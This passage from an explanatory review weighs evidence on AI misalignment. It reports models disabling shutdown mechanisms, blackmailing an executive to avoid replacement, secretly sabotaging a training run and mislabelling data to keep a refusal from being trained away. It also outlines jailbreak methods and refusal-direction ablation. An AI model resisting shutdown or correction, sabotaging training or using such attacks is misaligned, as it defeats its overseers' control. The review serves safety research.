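The share describes variation among the factors the researchers chose, and AISI says a different selection might have given a different split, so it does not mean that half of the bad behaviour was strategic. The results for individual factors are more informative.

Giving the model a goal, or putting that goal in conflict with the humans' goals, multiplied the rate of unsanctioned behaviour by roughly 1.5. Where either change had a clear effect on a model in a setting, the effect was in the expected direction 92% of the time. This consistency counts against the idea that each scenario exploits its own unrelated weakness. Threats to the model had less consistent effects, so the evidence that self-preservation drives the behaviour is weaker than the evidence for goal-following. Strategic factors showed no clear trend towards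 mattering more in more capable models, though those models seemed more sensitive to goal conflict.

Whether misbehaving would achieve anything had little effect on the models' behavior. In one setting, the user's calendar showed a meeting later that day with the recipient of an email, so the assistant could not keep the information from that person by failing to send it. An assistant that withholds emails in order to keep information from people should send the email in that case. The researchers take the small effect as some evidence that models respond more to the prominent parts of a story than to the consequences of their actions. But they introduced threats and conflicts over several paragraphs and were much subtler about consequences, so the models may not have noticed that misbehaving would achieve nothing.

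Models also misbehaved much less when the prompt told them to avoid actions that people would disapprove of, or to consult people when unsure. We would expect this if some of the original behaviour came from unclear expectations, but an obedient model with bad goals might respond the same way. Irrelevant material increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models, decreased it in Meta's and had almost no effect on Google's, a pattern that is hard to explain by any motive.

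Even a strong response to a strategic factor can have an innocent explanation. In a setting about buying computer chips, a user asks the assistant to send an email opposing an urgent purchase. The Claude 4.5 models almost always sent it when there was no goal conflict, but failed to send it more often when there was one. The researchers read the transcripts and found that the models often asked the user for clarification first, which a serious disagreement inside a company might justify. The judges still counted the delay as unsanctioned because the decision was urgent.

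Averages over settings can also mislead. GPT-5 behaved in an unsanctioned way in 678 of 7,557 runs, or 9%, but all 678 came from one setting, in which a model summarising security decisions could leave out a mistaken one. The researchers say confusion about the task may explain some of the failures there. From the 9% figure alone, a reader might expect GPT-5 to occasionally suppress messages about its own replacement, but it never did so in 347 runs.

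AISI concludes that behaviour in earlier one-off demonstrations was partly "indicative of genuine misalignment in these situations", which seems stronger than the results support. AISI says that a goal conflict might increase deletions because the model pursues its goal against people, or because the conflict draws attention to the opportunity to delete. The study is good evidence that goal conflict causes more unsanctioned behaviour in these settings. But that behaviour would be misalignment only if the models represented it as against their principals' intent, and showing this requires other evidence.

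### Tuning a scenario until it fails

If researchers tune a scenario until it produces harm, almost any later change to it can seem to reveal a motive in the model. The first versions of Järviniemi and colleagues' settings typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour, so the researchers revised them until some appeared. They think this is common in misalignment research, and it is acceptable when the aim is only to show that a safeguard can fail. Using the tuned scenario to explain why the model misbehaves is an error, which they call circular analysis.

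Suppose that a threat of replacement has no effect on a model but small details of wording do. Averaged over many wordings, the model misbehaves 5% of the time, with or without a threat. A researcher tries 50 prompts that include a threat, finds one with a rate of 40%, and removes the threat from that prompt. This also breaks up the unusual combination of details that produced the high rate, so the rate will probably fall back towards 5%. If it falls all the way to 5%, the odds ratio is almost 13, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the model was protecting itself.

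If a version of a prompt is chosen for its high rate of harmful outputs, the rate may fall after any edit, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Rerunning the chosen version unedited would reveal this if the high rate came from chance, because the rate would drop anyway. It would not reveal a high rate that depended on the exact wording, which is the same in every rerun. A better check is to make irrelevant edits as well. If changing the date reduces the rate as much as removing a threat does, removing the threat has no special effect.

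Järviniemi and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by testing each revision on randomly chosen combinations of factors and randomly chosen models. They kept revisions that raised the average rate of misbehaviour over these combinations, which should not favour runs with a threat over runs without one. They therefore think their comparisons between factors are fairly safe. But they still searched for settings in which models misbehave, and they say it is unclear how well the results carry over to more natural settings.

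Real incidents avoid some of this trouble because nobody tuned the situation, and investigators can replay them with one detail changed. But investigators only hear about runs that went wrong, so changing a detail may reduce the harm in a replay even if that detail didn't cause it.

### The dispute over shutdown

The best-known disagreement about this kind of evidence concerns models that prevent their own shutdown. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Each model had a list of maths problems and ran a command to fetch the next one (*Revisiting the shutdown problem*, 2026). Partway through, a message warned that the machine would shut down. The researchers counted a run as resistance if the model still answered later problems. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5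 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism. Some did so in up to 97% of runs despite an explicit instruction not to interfere.

Critics objected that the models were trying to finish their task. The models were asked in the same prompt to answer every problem and to allow a shutdown that would make this impossible. Some analysts blamed ambiguous instructions and poor training incentives for the apparent disobedience, according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*.

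Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, tested this explanation on Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar environment. When the prompt warned the model that it might be shut down and told it to comply, it complied at once in 84% of runs. When the prompt instead made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else, the model complied in all 1,000 runs. It also complied every time when the prompt added that the developers would wipe it and replace it with a newer model. If the model had a strong drive to survive, we would most expect it to resist in this last case.

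They also moved the shutdown to after the model had submitted its answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro and two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, then complied every time, even under the original wording. This control is useful because it changes the conflict between instructions without making the shutdown instruction more forceful. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), a paper on standards of evidence in this field, treats the episode as an example of what happens when experimenters omit such controls.

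Palisade Research, where Schlatter and colleagues did their work, also tested clearer instructions. Its most forceful wording required the model to allow shutdown even with the task unfinished, and gave this priority over "literally any other instruction". According to Futurism's *Go Out Swinging*, Palisade found that clearer instructions reduced resistance to shutdown but often did not eliminate it. TRT World (2025) reported that most models complied with the clarified instructions, the exceptions being Grok 4 and o3.

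Grok 4 is the hardest case for the critics. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* reports that the model still avoided shutdown 67% of the time when the prompt said to allow it even if this interfered with the current task, an instruction that is difficult to call ambiguous. The most forceful wording lowered the rate to 2%, which reduces the odds by a factor of about 100. If one extra sentence almost removes a drive to avoid shutdown, that drive cannot be very strong compared with the model's tendency to follow instructions. But 2% would still be a serious failure rate for an off switch. The paper also points out that most results for the other twelve models read more naturally as evidence against widespread resistance.

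A strong habit of finishing tasks, acquired in training that rewards completing them, would explain more of these results than ambiguity alone. It would account for the models' resistance to shutdown even when a person would find the instructions clear, and for their compliance once they had finished the problems. But neither this habit nor a survival drive predicts Schlatter and colleagues' finding that models obeyed the shutdown instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers normally put their standing instructions. Palisade also found in earlier experiments that a warning in the prompt that the model would never run again increased resistance in every model tested. That looks like evidence of self-preservation, although the researchers called the warning unrealistic and thought the models probably recognised it as fiction.

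The remaining disagreement is partly about what would be worrying. Some researchers reply to the critics that resisting shutdown in order to finish a task is the reasoning they have warned about. An agent that does not value survival for its own sake can still realise that it cannot finish a job once someone switches it off. Since this holds for almost any job, they expect better reasoners to resist in more situations. On this view, a prompt that stops one kind of interference does not prevent the many other harmful actions that would help with a task.

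The critics answer that the source of the goal matters. If the model takes its goals from the prompt, a developer can add a constraint that outranks the task, and better models should understand it more reliably. A model with a settled preference for survival might ignore the constraint, and would keep that preference even when the prompt gave it no reason to resist. The two kinds of model would therefore behave differently in a shutdown test with no unfinished task. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini all complied in that test. Rajamanoharan and Nanda say this environment is too noisy to measure a mild preference for survival, and they do not claim to have ruled one out.

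### Blackmail

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* describes an experiment that is also open to dispute, in which 16 models acted as agents inside fictional companies. In the blackmail scenario, the model could use compromising information about an executive to prevent its replacement. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs. The paper identifies two triggers, a threat to the model and a conflict between its goal and the company's. It also reports that models acknowledged the ethical constraints in their reasoning and went ahead anyway, which on its face fits misalignment better than a mistake.

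However, a model's stated reasons may not cause its behavior. *Thought Branches* (2025) tested this by removing sentences from models' reasoning in the blackmail scenario and having the models continue from that point many times. Sentences about self-preservation had almost no effect on the decision to blackmail. They were also the easiest to remove, since the models usually stopped restating the idea after one to four attempts to remove it. Sentences that made plans had more effect. The decision seemed to come from noticing the leverage and working out how to use it.

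The threat of replacement may still matter. The experiment edited the model's reasoning but not its situation, so the model could still respond to the threat. The threat may increase blackmail by making the leverage useful, even if the sentences the model writes about its survival have no influence. Researchers have to change the threat itself to find out whether it matters.

Newer models do much better on this test. Anthropic says its models have not blackmailed in these evaluations since Claude Haiku 4.5, according to The Jerusalem Post. Its new training materials included explanations of the principles behind good conduct and fictional stories in which AIs behave admirably under stress. *From 8B to Frontier*, a follow-up, tested 22 models for blackmail, espionage and murder under five sets of instructions, ranging from safety reminders to explicit permission. It found that OpenAI and Anthropic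 had largely mitigated the problem in their latest models.

A good score on a well-known scenario is hard to interpret, because training can teach a model to recognise that kind of story without changing much else. The best check is a scenario that looks different but gives the model a similar reason to misbehave. Claude Opus 4.8 is newer than the models that stopped blackmailing, yet it gave wrong labels in most of Lynch and colleagues' calls when the correct label would have trained away a refusal. Training may have removed a real propensity for blackmail, but it did not remove every tendency to put an outcome ahead of an operator's instructions.

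### Runs that never reach a decision

A low rate of harm can also come from a model that never gets far enough to choose. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, studied conflicts in which a model must either do something harmful or lose a goal that the prompt gave it. They sort each run into three outcomes: the model takes the harmful action, refuses it, or does neither. The harm rate is then a product of two numbers,

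$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{decision}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{decision}),$$

where a decision means either the harmful action or a refusal.

Researchers put the same 94 conflicts into three simulated inboxes. When the prompt stated the facts and described the harmful action as the only way to save the goal, the model took that action in 45.3% of runs. The rate fell to 25.4% when the model could see the relevant messages but had to work out for itself which action would save the goal. It fell to 2.8% when the model also had to find the messages.

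In 84% of those runs, the model neither took the harmful action nor refused it, so an evaluator who saw only the last figure could overestimate how cautious the model had become. Of the 16% that ended in a decision, about 17.5% ended in harm. If a more capable model always reached a decision and split its decisions in the same way, its harm rate would be over six times as high. This projection is rough, because the conflicts this model resolved may differ from those it did not.

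The form of the answer also affected the model's choices. When the prompt gave all the facts in a short story, the model chose the harmful action in 47.8% of runs if it described its next step in a sentence and in 73.8% if it had to call a tool. It reached decisions slightly less often with the tool, but a much larger share of those decisions were harmful. Tests in which a model only describes what it would do may therefore underestimate how often it acts harmfully as an agent.

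In another experiment, the researchers inserted a one-token answer to a forced choice, called a prefill, into the model's response before asking it to act. The model took the harmful action about 98% of the time when the inserted answer was the harmful choice and about 3% of the time when it was a refusal. A harmful action that follows such a prefill therefore shows little about what the model would have chosen without the prefill.

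Jaipersaud and Creager tested only one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, so the percentages may not apply to others, though the decomposition is arithmetic and holds for any model. An author who checked 30 of the inbox runs agreed with the automated judge on only 25. Lynch and colleagues first measured a mislabelling rate of 50.0% for Opus 4.8 in their labelling experiment, but some calls had reached a 10,000-token limit before the model gave its label. Raising the limit to 32,000 tokens increased the rate to 74.4%.

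### Models that suspect a test

Language models sometimes write that a scenario looks like an evaluation. If they behave differently for that reason, the measured rate of harmful behavior can be too low or too high. A model that behaves well because it detects a test will look safer in the test than it is in use. A model that treats the scenario as fiction may take harmful actions because the story seems to require them, and so look more dangerous than it is.

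There is some evidence for both. Anthropic reported, in a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more often when its reasoning stated that the scenario was real. In the shutdown environment, a third of the runs where Gemini 2.5 Pro did not comply immediately included speculation that the warning was a trick, or that the actual puzzle was to finish the maths despite the shutdown. On that reading of the prompt, getting around the shutdown would be the correct solution.

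Comparing runs where a model mentions a test with runs where it doesn't is weak evidence of whether suspicion changes its behavior, because nobody assigned the suspicion at random. A model may be more likely to mention a test when it reasons for longer or when the auditor's message is clumsy, and either could also affect what it does. A model can also suspect a test without writing so. In one of Lynch and colleagues' scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro could secretly alter a training run that it had objected to. It secretly sabotaged the run in 7 of the 12 runs where it mentioned a possible evaluation and in 4 of the 8 where it did not, a difference far too small to interpret with 20 runs. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro voiced suspicion more often than any other model and was the only one that secretly changed the training itself, and the researchers could not rule out a connection.

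A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also interfere with experiments that change one factor, because the factor may change how realistic the scenario seems. Järviniemi and colleagues checked this in the Claude 4.5 models, which mentioned being tested more often than the other models whose reasoning the researchers could read. Goal conflict increased the odds of such a remark, at most about doubling them. The experiment underestimates the effect of goal conflict in real use if suspicion makes these models behave better, and overestimates it if suspicion makes them play along with the story.

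Researchers can try to make scenarios more realistic, but it is not obvious which details matter. Adding irrelevant material to a simulated office had only modest effects on how often the Claude 4.5 models mentioned a test. A reasoning tag that appears in several well-known alignment experiments had a small effect on behaviour in the most capable group of models. This fits researchers' suspicion that models have learned to associate the tag with tests.

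### How strong the evidence is

*Lessons from a chimp* (Summerfield and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI scheming with the 1970s studies in which psychologists tried to teach apes to use language. According to Gupta and colleagues' summary, it argues that both fields attributed human traits too readily, relied on anecdotes and described behaviour in mental terms that the evidence did not justify. Järviniemi and colleagues add that it criticises research on propensities for lacking clear hypotheses and proper control conditions. Their own study, which is partly a response to this critique, has a registered plan, many settings and randomly varied factors. It addresses the complaints about anecdotes and controls better than the complaint about mental terms, since the researchers say they never managed to test an explicit model of what the language models believe or want.

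Gupta and colleagues propose that researchers say which of three kinds of evidence they have. Behavioural evidence shows how often a model does something under stated conditions and scoring rules. Functional evidence shows that the behaviour reliably causes a further effect, such as misleading people, across reasonable variations in the setting. Causal-mechanistic evidence shows why the behaviour happens, and requires experiments that intervene on the supposed cause and test other explanations. They complain that readers often take words like "deception" and "self-preservation" as claims about causes when a study has measured only behaviour.

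Whether a result is causal or behavioural evidence depends on the claim it is used to support. Gupta and colleagues count a prompt condition as a possible cause, so a randomised change to the prompt can give causal evidence that goal conflict raises the rate of misbehaviour. The same data would be only behavioural evidence that a model is pursuing a goal of its own. In the shutdown experiments, clarifying the instructions gives causal evidence that their wording affects how often the model resists, but the original rate of resistance is only behavioural evidence of a survival drive.

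The behavioural evidence is also uncertain because someone has to decide which outputs count as harmful. Gupta and colleagues rescored the same model answers using different judge models and different rules for borderline scores, and the measured rate of misalignment ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. That is an odds ratio of about 3.9, much larger than the typical effect of goal conflict in AISI's study. Comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons between studies because the same judge scores both conditions. They can still be biased if the change to the scenario also influences the judge, for instance by making an ordinary delay look like defiance.

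Agreement between judges and people does not fully solve this, because a language model and human raters can agree on a label without good grounds for it. Gupta and colleagues audited DeceptionBench, a deception benchmark whose developers report 97.1% agreement with human raters. They found that 18% of its scenarios lacked the information needed to decide whether the model had been deceptive.

One objection to strict standards is that they can delay action on serious risks, as demands for more evidence once delayed tobacco regulation. Gupta and colleagues accept that behavioural evidence alone can justify monitoring, incident reports and outside evaluation. A developer who sees a model disable its off switch has reason to restrict the model at once, even if the model later turns out to have misread its instructions.

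## Repeated sampling: consistent and erratic failures

Investigators can also learn from rerunning a model without changing anything. Suppose an agent has deleted the code that monitors it, and investigators restore the same files, instructions and conversation, then run the agent 100 more times. If it deletes the code in 97 of those runs, deletion is its normal response to that situation. If it does so in three, the original deletion depended heavily on which tokens happened to be sampled. Neither result shows why the agent deleted the code. An agent might delete it 97 times to escape oversight, or because it misreads the same ambiguous comment every time.

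### Bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used repeated runs to ask whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong outcome or by being a "hot mess" whose failures serve no goal. They borrowed a standard division of error from statistics:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}.$$

Bias is how far the average answer lies from the correct one, as when kitchen scales always read 50 grams too high. Variance is how widely the answers scatter around their own average, as when scales give different readings for the same weight. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error, with both added up over all the questions in a test. It is 0 if the model repeats each error every time, and 1 if all the error comes from scatter around a correct average.

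The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, usually with at least 30 samples per question. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software bugs for an agent to fix, and questions about the model's own attitudes, such as whether it would accept being disconnected. Most of the tasks had a definite correct answer, because bias is defined relative to a target. On one question about disconnection, which the researchers picked for its unusually high variance, Sonnet 4 switched between the two options on almost every run, so an evaluator who asked it only once could have reported either attitude.

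Errors became less consistent as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Questions that need more reasoning tend to be harder, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer runs were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent.

That comparison doesn't show that long reasoning causes erratic errors, because a model may reason longer in runs where it has already gone wrong. When the researchers gave the models larger reasoning budgets, error-incoherence fell slightly for all of them except Sonnet 4, which is evidence against length itself being the cause. Even so, investigators should be slower to assume that a harmful action at the end of a long task would happen again on a rerun.

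Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. On easy questions, the remaining errors became more consistent as the models grew. On the hardest questions, variance fell more slowly than bias, so the errors tended to become less consistent, though this trend was noisy. When the researchers trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function, bias also fell faster than variance as the networks grew.

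### The yes-or-no case

Many safety tests record only whether a run was harmful. Suppose harm occurs with probability $p$ on some input. Write a harmful run as $(1, 0)$ and a harmless one as $(0, 1)$. The correct outcome is $(0, 1)$, and the average over many runs is $(p, 1-p)$. Under squared error, known as the Brier score in this setting,

$$\text{Bias}^2 = p^2 + p^2 = 2p^2.$$

A harmful run lies at a squared distance of $2(1-p)^2$ from the average, and a harmless run at $2p^2$. Weighting each by how often it occurs gives

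$$\text{Variance} = p \cdot 2(1-p)^2 + (1-p) \cdot 2p^2 = 2p(1-p).$$

The total error is $2p$, so

$$\text{Error-incoherence} = \frac{2p(1-p)}{2p} = 1 - p.$$

At $p = 0.3$, squared bias is 0.18, variance is 0.42 and error-incoherence is 0.7. At $p = 0.9$, the figures are 1.62, 0.18 and 0.1. For a single input with a yes-or-no outcome, then, error-incoherence equals the probability that the model behaves well, so it adds no information beyond the harm rate.

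A model that rarely acts harmfully may still do so for the same reason each time. For example, an agent might delete its monitoring code to escape oversight whenever it notices the code, but notice it in only 30% of runs. Its error-incoherence is 0.7, which looks erratic, although the same motive produces every deletion. If a developer moved the code to a more prominent file and the agent then noticed it in 90% of runs, the score would drop to 0.1 with no change to the agent. An agent that deleted the code in 90% of runs because it mistakenly thought the code was unnecessary would also score 0.1. Error-incoherence alone therefore cannot establish whether a model is misaligned.

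The measure is more useful when evaluators pool many inputs. A 5% harm rate in ordinary use gives a score of 0.95 if the failures are spread evenly across inputs, and 0 if one input in twenty fails every time.

The measured variance also depends on what the evaluator holds fixed. For the multiple-choice science and general knowledge questions, Hägele and colleagues placed ten different sets of example questions in the prompt and ran the model three times with each. A model that erred every time with three of the sets and never with the other seven would have $p = 0.3$ and, in the yes-or-no case, a score of 0.7. Yet rerunning the same prompt would always give the same result. The variance would come entirely from the conditions, as it would for a behaviour that training had tied to a hidden trigger. To distinguish such variance from chance, evaluators need enough runs of each exact prompt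 to compare the variation within prompts with the variation between them.

### Objections to the study

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the word "incoherence" is misleading. In ordinary English, an incoherent agent cannot carry out a plan, but the paper's measure is only the share of a model's error that comes from variance rather than bias. The post's example is a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its incoherence score is high because nearly all of its error is variance, but it makes hardly any errors, so the score is no reason to think it incapable of pursuing a harmful goal.

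The post also disputes the link between bias and misalignment. The smallest networks in the imitation experiment missed the target consistently because they lacked the ability to reach it, not because they had a propensity to aim elsewhere. This objection seems right, and it applies to any test in which incompetence can make a model fail the same way every time.

Another complaint is that the paper assumes away deceptive schemers, models that hide their aims during testing. A schemer that took the same harmful action in every test would show up as bias, so the framework does not exclude all of them. But if a schemer behaved well throughout testing, only its unintended errors could be measured, and those could be as scattered as any other model's. One commenter adds that acting at random is often the best strategy, as in games where a predictable player loses. A model that sabotaged a random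 5% of runs to avoid leaving a pattern would score 0.95.

The finding that errors scatter more on longer tasks is an empirical result that does not follow from those tasks being harder. Another commenter thought it was trivial, since harder tasks lead to more mistakes and mistakes are variance. But a model can make the same mistake every time, and in the yes-or-no case, more frequent errors on an input lower the score.

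The evidence on size is weaker. The post points out that for Gemma 3, another family of open models, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions on one benchmark and rose slightly in the hardest. One of the paper's authors replied in the comments, accepted that "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligence, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. An earlier abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* used "incoherence" where the current one has "error-incoherence". In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between error-incoherence and model intelligence "inconsistent" and describe the effect of task length as their most robust finding.

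One commenter defended the study, arguing that a highly capable system with one wrong objective should usually fail in the same way, because it would know which action served that objective best. Scattered failures would then count somewhat against such an objective. But the commenter thought the results were "extremely weak evidence" about much more capable systems. The researchers note that their tasks probably involved no serious mismatch between what training rewarded and what developers intended. They worry that bias would come to dominate as models improve if there were such a mismatch.

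### One harmful output in 10,000 runs

A model that produces a harmful output once in every 10,000 runs on average has about a 63% chance of producing at least one in 10,000 runs, but only a 0.3% chance in 30. An evaluator who wants a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour needs about 30,000 runs. As a rule of thumb, if $n$ runs produce no harm, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that the harm rate is below about $3/n$, so after 30 clean runs it could still be nearly 10%.

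By the same arithmetic, a single alarming transcript is weaker evidence about a model when it was picked from many runs. Suppose one model acts harmfully in 5% of runs and another in one run in 10,000, and an evaluator tests one of them without knowing which. If the evaluator runs it once and sees harm, that result is 500 times as likely from the first model as from the second. But if the evaluator runs it 100,000 times and publishes the worst transcript, either model would almost certainly have produced a harmful one, so its existence doesn't help identify the model. The number of harmful runs would, since the first model would produce about 5,000 and the second about 10.

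Anyone who publishes such a transcript should therefore report how many runs it came from, including runs on abandoned versions of the prompt. Even then, one example leaves the rate very uncertain. A single harmful output in 10,000 runs is compatible with a true rate from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800. Incidents in real use are harder to interpret, because often nobody knows how many similar runs went well.

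In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much harmful behavior goes undetected when a model is tested with one answer per request. They gave five small models 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak. They first took one answer per request using greedy sampling, which always picks the most probable next token, then drew 10,000 answers at random for each request and had another model judge them.

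| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

At this scale, even rare errors by the judge matter a great deal. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests even from a model that never produced a harmful one. The figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge errs less often than that, at least on Olmo's answers, but false alarms could still explain much of the lower percentages. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges are fallible. People could check the flagged answers by hand.

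Drawing 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by adjusting its internal activations, draw answers from that version, and weight each one by how much less likely the original model was to write it:

$$\hat H(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P_{\text{original}}(o_i \mid x)}{P_{\text{unsafe}}(o_i \mid x)}\, h(o_i),$$

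where $o_i$ is the $i$-th answer and $h$ is 1 if the judge calls it harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful answer 20% of the time and the original gives the same answer 0.01% of the time. In 500 draws, about 100 will be harmful, each with a weight of 0.0005, and the estimate comes out at 0.0001. The original model would probably have produced no harmful answers in 500 draws. The method needs access to the model's weights, and with few draws it can miss kinds of harm that the unsafe version rarely produces.

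These estimates also changed sharply with wording. Grok-3 wrote 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request, none intended as a jailbreak. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million for the original wording and 19% for the worst paraphrase. Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates such gaps somewhat, but direct sampling confirmed that the paraphrases with the highest estimates produced harmful answers sooner. Ten thousand runs of one exact prompt without a harmful answer may therefore be weak evidence of how the model will respond to the same question in slightly different words.

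### Forecasting behaviour at deployment scale

A model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, will produce one harmful output a day on average. A developer who sees one in a day has no reason to think that the policy changed or that an attacker was involved, but ten would be a reason to investigate. The developer needs to know the expected rate to judge whether a day's count is unusual, and that rate may be too low to measure before release.

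Jones and colleagues developed a way to forecast it. They estimate the elicitation probability of each query in a small test set, and then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows as the set gets larger. If $Q(n)$ is the level that only one query in $n$ reaches, they find that

$$-\log Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k}$$

for large $n$, where $C$ and $k$ are constants fitted to the ten highest probabilities in the test set. Suppose that one query in 100 reaches a probability of $10^{-6}$ and one in 1,000 reaches $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase, one query in 10,000 should reach about $10^{-2.7}$, or one in 460, and one in 100,000 should reach about one in 60. The test set might contain no harmful outputs at all and still give warning of queries that elicit them fairly often.

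For requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. In most of these experiments, they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little compute but misses other ways of saying the same thing. They also wrote 100,000 sets of developer instructions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and forecast the highest probability that any of them would lead it to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer. The average error was 0.05, or 0.14 for questions where no instructions in the test set had made the bad answer the more likely one. These questions were multiple-choice, so the forecasts may not carry over to what an agent does with real tools.

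Angell and colleagues made estimates for harmful answers in general instead of a single specific answer. Using 30% of their paraphrased requests, they accurately predicted the worst cases among the other 70%. But they divided the paraphrases at random, so different wordings of the same request could appear in both groups, which makes the prediction easier than it would be for new requests.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) study rare behaviour in models whose weights are private. They break a rare event into a series of less rare ones. For example, if 10% of prompts produce an answer above some length, 10% of those produce a much longer one, and so on, four such steps reach an event with a probability of one in 10,000. At each step they generate new prompts similar to those that passed the last threshold, so they don't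 have to wait for the rare event to occur by chance. They tested ten open models as well as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and needed as few as 200 evaluations.

So far, Eshra and colleagues have applied their method only to excessively long and repetitive answers, which waste computing power but are not harmful as sabotage is. They use greedy sampling throughout, so their probabilities cover variation between prompts but not the randomness of drawing tokens. The prompts come from a mathematical recipe based on another model's vocabulary, and the estimates changed substantially when they used a different model for the recipe. They therefore present their figures as reference measures for comparing models, not as rates in deployment. OpenAI's deployment simulation uses more realistic conversations, but they note that it loses precision when the behaviour is rare enough.

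Red-teamers can find rare failures faster by searching for prompts that cause them. Jones and colleagues warn that such a search may find failures too rare to occur in practice, and may miss common ones by searching the wrong prompts. The weakness of forecasts is that they assume future queries will resemble the test set. The researchers checked their forecasts on sets up to 1,000 times larger than the test set, but always with queries from the same source. Developers can draw test queries from past use or a small trial release, but attackers adapt their queries to the model, and users find new tasks for it.

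## What jailbreaks change inside a model

Attackers look for inputs on which $H(x)$ is high even though the model would refuse the same request if it were stated plainly. The harmful output alone doesn't show how such an attack worked. The attack may have kept the model from recognising the request as harmful, or the model may have recognised the harm and answered anyway. Researchers can partly distinguish these cases by looking at the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token.

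### What attackers exploit

Role-play attacks place a harmful request in a fictional scene and give the model a persona. They exploit a skill that developers want, since some models learn in training to play assigned roles. Other attacks create a conflict between instructions, so that the model must break a rule to be as helpful as the prompt requires. A third kind exploits the model's tendency to continue a pattern. The attacker fills the context with example dialogues in which an assistant answers harmful questions, and the model then answers the attacker's question too.

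With a forced opening, or prefill, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. Attackers can also hide instructions in a file or web page that an agent reads through a tool. The model receives data and commands in one stream of tokens and may mistake one for the other, so the attacker need not be the user. Attackers also disguise requests, for instance with a cipher, so that they no longer resemble those the model learned to refuse in safety training.

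These labels describe the text of an attack, and many attacks combine several of them. Two prompts from the same family may still affect a model in different ways.

### The refusal direction

At each layer of the network, the activations for a token form a long list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 13 open chat models on harmful and harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group and took the difference:

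$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}.$$

They then erased the part of each activation that lay along $r$. If the space had only two dimensions and $r$ pointed along the first, the activation (3, 4) would become (0, 4). Models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests now tended to comply. When the researchers added $r$ instead, the models refused harmless requests too. One declined to describe the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Since the researchers could switch refusal off and on, the direction must help to cause refusal rather than merely accompany it. They also found that adversarial suffixes, which are strings optimised by computer search to break a model's refusals, interfere with the same direction.

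Even so, removing the direction did not always stop a model from refusing. With $r$ permanently erased, Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of 159 requests when it had no system prompt, but to only 22.6% with its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines. The system prompt made little difference to Qwen 7B.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) corrected the single-direction account in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*. They computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of dangerous requests, of incomplete questions and of tasks the model cannot do. In one Gemma model, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular, and some pairs were close to perpendicular.

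Yet adding any of the 11 directions made the models refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. The choice of direction mostly affected the style of the refusal. Erasing the safety direction almost eliminated refusals on safety grounds, but the models still refused roughly 30–50% of the incomplete or impossible requests. In a related 2025 result, Wollschläger and colleagues found whole families of directions that can each control refusal, according to *Minionese* (2026).

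Unlike a jailbreak prompt, erasing a direction changes the policy. The experiment shows that the weights can still produce harmful answers once refusal is gone, but not that the unaltered model was inclined to give them.

### Recognising harm without refusing

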